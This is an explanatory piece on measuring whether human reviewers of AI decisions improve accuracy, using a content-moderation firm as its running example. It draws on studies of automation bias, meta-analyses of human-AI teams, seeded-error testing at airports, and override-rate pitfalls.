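Some defenders of human review hold that people deserve to have another person consider a serious decision about them, even if a machine would be right as often. On this view, a refused asylum seeker is wronged if nobody listened to them, even if the refusal was correct. This argument doesn't depend on reviewers catching errors, so experiments on automation bias can't refute it. But it requires reviewers to pay attention, and an approval given in a second shows no more respect than an automatic one.

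The remaining argument is that people can handle cases the model never saw or has misread. An article in The Parliament Magazine calling for mandatory tests of human oversight accepts that oversight sometimes works, as when operators of automated cars step in or child welfare staff correct bad advice. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

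*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a case where human review helped. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave risk scores to reports of child neglect and abuse, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff deciding which reports to investigate were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

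The firm could apply this to appeals against removed messages and suspended accounts. If ten people a day appealed and a moderator spent ten minutes on each, the appeals would use 100 of the team's 650 minutes, leaving less time for flagged messages. Each appeal should go to a moderator who did not make the first decision, and that moderator should read the sender's explanation and the whole conversation before seeing the classifier's score.

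## Testing whether the person improves the result

Appeals and routine reviews both take up moderators' time, and the firm can measure whether that time improves decisions. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents, similarly treats the success rate of human review as something to measure. The basic test compares the model alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. A common mistake is not testing the model alone. If moderators do better with the classifier than without it, the firm still doesn't know whether the classifier would have done better on its own.

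### Running the comparison

The firm could take 2,000 random messages that people have labelled without seeing the classifier's verdict.

1. The classifier decides every message by itself.
2. Half of the moderators decide messages 1 to 1,000 without the classifier's verdict and the rest with it. The other moderators do the reverse, so nobody sees the same message twice.
3. An analyst compares all three sets of decisions with the labels, counting missed harmful messages and wrong removals separately.

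Some decisions in live use prevent us from observing whether they were right. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get around this by randomly choosing the cases in which the decision-maker sees the AI's advice. Comparing the two groups then shows whether the advice helps, although the error rate of each group remains unknown.

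A study of about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk-scoring formula made a judge's decisions more accurate. The formula recommended either cash bail or release without payment, and the judge saw the recommendation in about half the cases. Seeing it did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

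### What earlier comparisons found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

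On average, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger party (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and a 73% accurate AI for three tasks, including identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

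The type of task mattered too. Combining people with AI worsened results on decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to improve them on creating content (*g* = 0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. Most human-in-the-loop review is a decision between fixed options. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

One objection is that the AI systems in these studies were old. Recchia and colleagues note that the analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, has since answered the objection by using AI agents to find and summarise experiments on generative AI. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual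 experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Better models also outperform people more often, and in the earlier analysis combinations did worse than the AI alone in such cases.

The newer estimate has weaknesses too. Only 171 of its 1,955 measurements come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only a small amount of the agents' work.

A second objection is that most experiments are short laboratory tasks. Participants usually can't phone a customer or look up a file, which is what makes a real reviewer useful. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the tasks researchers choose may not represent practical use. They also point out that average accuracy can hide a benefit if people prevent a few extremely serious errors. Neither analysis settles how far the losses carry over to a hospital or a benefits office, so each organisation has a reason to run its own comparison.

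### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In two recent experiments, a program divided the cases between people and an AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences that needed fact-checking, taken from chatbot answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used harder and more varied questions, including science problems and conversations in which somebody might be lying.

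In two other experiments, clinicians saw the AI's answer and made the final decision themselves. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources.

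| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jain and colleagues** | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| **Xu and colleagues** | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| ***From Tool to Teammate*** | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| **Chanda and colleagues** | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

(The AI-alone figure for Chanda and colleagues follows from their counts of physicians' decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the gap between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it could be chance.)

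The combination did best in Jain and colleagues' experiment because people checked only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. Giving people search results and quotations, but not the AI's verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The estimated gain from dividing the cases is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

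Xu and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate data and gained almost nothing. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. The AI's confidence was also about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones, so the program could not pick out which items to send to people. The participants were crowd workers, and specialists might have been right more often where the AI was wrong.

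### When review raises accuracy

A short formula explains why a reviewer can make a good model worse. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *o* the overcorrection rate and *c* the catch rate. The model is right on a share *p* of cases, and the reviewer leaves a share 1 − *o* of those alone. It is wrong on a share 1 − *p*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those. Adding the two gives

accuracy with review = *p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

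Review helps only if this is greater than *p*, which happens when

*o* < *c*(1 − *p*) / *p*

The table shows the limit for a reviewer who catches half of the model's errors.

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Overcorrection rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 125 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 98% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.05% |

A reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of right answers therefore improves the results of a model that is 90% accurate but worsens those of one that is 98% accurate. The firm could lose the benefit of its moderators' work by installing a better classifier, even if the moderators worked exactly as before.

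The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study overcorrected too often to improve on the AI. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. At that catch rate, they would make the result worse if their overcorrection rate exceeded 4.8%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right, a rate of 10.4%. In most of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it. The AI improved the physicians' accuracy, as in the study's title, but their final decisions were less accurate than the AI's alone.

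The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a model's error is ten times as bad as spoiling a right answer, the limit on the overcorrection rate is ten times higher, and it is ten times lower if spoiling a right answer is the worse error by that factor. Among the 650 messages that the firm's classifier flags under threshold A, only 160 (25%) are harmful. A moderator who rescued half of the 490 harmless ones would improve accuracy even after letting through every harmful message. If letting a harmful message through is ten times as bad as removing a harmless one, that moderator can let through at most 15% of the harmful messages before the review does more harm than good. The firm's moderators let through 10% at that threshold, so their review is still worthwhile.

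### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations don't measure *c* or *o* and instead report how often reviewers overrule the machine. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each check 2,000 decisions by a model that gets 100 of them wrong.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions put right | 40 | 10 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Errors remaining | 80 | 140 |
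| **Accuracy (95% without review)** | **96%** | **93%** |

Ana and Ben both have an override rate of 3%, but Ana improves the result and Ben makes it worse, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a person is helping. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about high correction rates and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

The firm can compare Ana with Ben without rechecking all 2,000 decisions, because a reviewer affects accuracy only by changing the model's answers. An expert can judge the 60 changed cases without knowing which answer came from the model. Ana's net gain of 20 is uncertain by about 14 either way, so 60 changes are just enough to show that she helps. This check does not show how many errors she missed.

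A trend in the override rate is ambiguous too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots flagged by an AI system in the first year after their hospitals introduced it, and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the system was usually right or stopped checking, and the researchers could not tell which. A sudden change in the rate is still a good reason to investigate, as the heart-sound trial suggested.

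### Seeded errors

Measuring the catch rate requires known errors. These can be seeded, meaning placed in the review stream to see whether the reviewer notices them. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat. The system then reveals whether the threat was fake, and the screener examines the real bag again.

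Natural errors are often too rare to use instead of seeded ones. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, 100,000 reviews would contain only about 100 errors, and somebody would still have to find them independently. The firm's moderators, who together do 650 reviews a day, would need five months to do that many. Seeding errors into 3% of their reviews would produce 100 known errors in about five days.

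If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is about 60% to 78%. This is precise enough to distinguish a careful team from one that approves everything, but not to show that a new screen layout raised the rate from 70% to 75%. If they catch 280 of 400, the interval narrows to about 65% to 74%.

Scoring individual people takes more data. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million seeded images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport. With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Testing specialists recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences for someone, and reaching that took an average of 214 images per screener. The number needed rose each year as average scores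 approached 90%, because screeners who catch nearly everything are hard to tell apart.

Seeded scores predicted performance on real objects. The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with prohibited items in their bags, and screeners who did well on seeded images caught more of these items. But screeners caught a larger share of the seeded images than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% will probably find less than 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing people or years than for estimating how many real errors get through.

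One reason is that seeded images can look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 such images. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws may stop looking for weapons. The firm could avoid this by seeding real past mistakes with the names changed, and replacing them often enough that moderators don't recognise them.

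Seeding errors also tests reviewers only on the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may well have the same difficulty, in which case a firm that seeds only wrong statements will overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch.

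Several other problems affect how a firm should run the test:

- A moderator who rejected everything would catch every seeded error, so the stream needs known right decisions too. The airport's system could not measure false alarms properly.
- Because people miss fewer errors when errors are common, the catch rate may fall if the firm stops seeding.
- Screeners may relax once the system tells them that a bag contains no seeded threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the tests with real objects.
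- Seeding 3% of reviews takes about 20 of the moderators' 650 minutes a day, and the firm must make sure that no seeded message reaches a customer.

Where the test errors are inserted also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. The firm's classifier flags 80% of harmful messages and moderators recognise 90% of those, so seeding only the moderators' queue would give a detection rate of 90%. Seeding the incoming messages would give 72%, which is the rate that matters to the people receiving the messages.

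A firm can also track when real defects are found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether reviewers found each defect during review, afterwards or only once the product was in use. These errors are realistic, but the record leaves out any that nobody found.

### Warning signs in the logs

Software already records much of what reviewers do, so using logs takes less work than seeding errors. Logs can sometimes rule out a careful review, but they can't confirm one.

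| Sign | What it may reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Very short time per case** | Nobody could have read the material | An expert may need only seconds for an easy case |
| **Long run of approvals** | The reviewer has stopped deciding | An accurate model produces long runs |
| **Evidence left unopened** | The reviewer relied on the recommendation | The recommendation may have been easy to judge without it |
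| **High self-rated confidence** | The reviewer found the case clear | People who miss errors are often just as confident |

The firm can calculate how many approvals in a row should worry it. A careful reviewer who changes 3% of decisions at random points would have about three runs of 100 or more approvals in 2,000 decisions. A run of 300 would happen by chance less than once in 100 such batches. The firm has to redo the calculation for each queue, because errors may come in clusters.

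On-screen activity is just as hard to interpret. The hospital logs recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an AI alert to see more. Those who did so for 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings, as did those who did so for 45%. Radiologists in between agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least active group bypassed the system, while the most active group examined it critically.

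Confidence ratings are useful only when the firm compares them with accuracy. A moderator who reports 95% confidence but is right on 70% of cases with known answers needs feedback, while one who is unsure of the cases they get wrong can safely decide which messages to pass to a colleague. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) makes this comparison for radiologists, whose accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate gained more from AI.

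### Acting on the result

The person-alone result helps the firm decide what to change. Suppose moderators correct only 40% of the classifier's errors when they can see its verdict, but judge 85% of the same messages correctly when they can't. They have the necessary skill, but the review design keeps them from using it. The firm should change the design, and could hide the verdict until they decide or give them more time. If they judge only 40% correctly either way, redesigning the review won't help much, and they need more information, more training, or a different role.

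Narrowing the person's job makes sense when people beat the model on some kinds of case but not overall. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work this way may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard. The AI would read the scans it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, with the AI's advice shown only when the clinicians are unsure. He proposed this after an experiment in which 227 radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that outperformed most of them. Someone would still need to read a random sample of the cases the model decides alone.

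If people catch few errors and nobody can improve that, the firm should replace their check with one that works, such as a limit in the software or an independent classifier. Anthropic's planted-command test shows how to compare the two on the same cases. The firm should also test the replacement on seeded errors and decisions known to be right, since it too can fail or block too much. Moderators could use the time saved to handle appeals.

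The firm should stop using the model if moderators are as accurate without it, as the judge in Dane County was, unless it saves enough time to justify its cost and the bias it may introduce. The firm should also withdraw the system if every combination of model and reviewer makes too many serious errors.

A good result needs retesting because people and models both change. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the search results and quotations stopped helping as the fact-checkers gained practice, and the more directive kinds of help began to reduce their accuracy. The firm should repeat the comparison at regular intervals and whenever it replaces the classifier.
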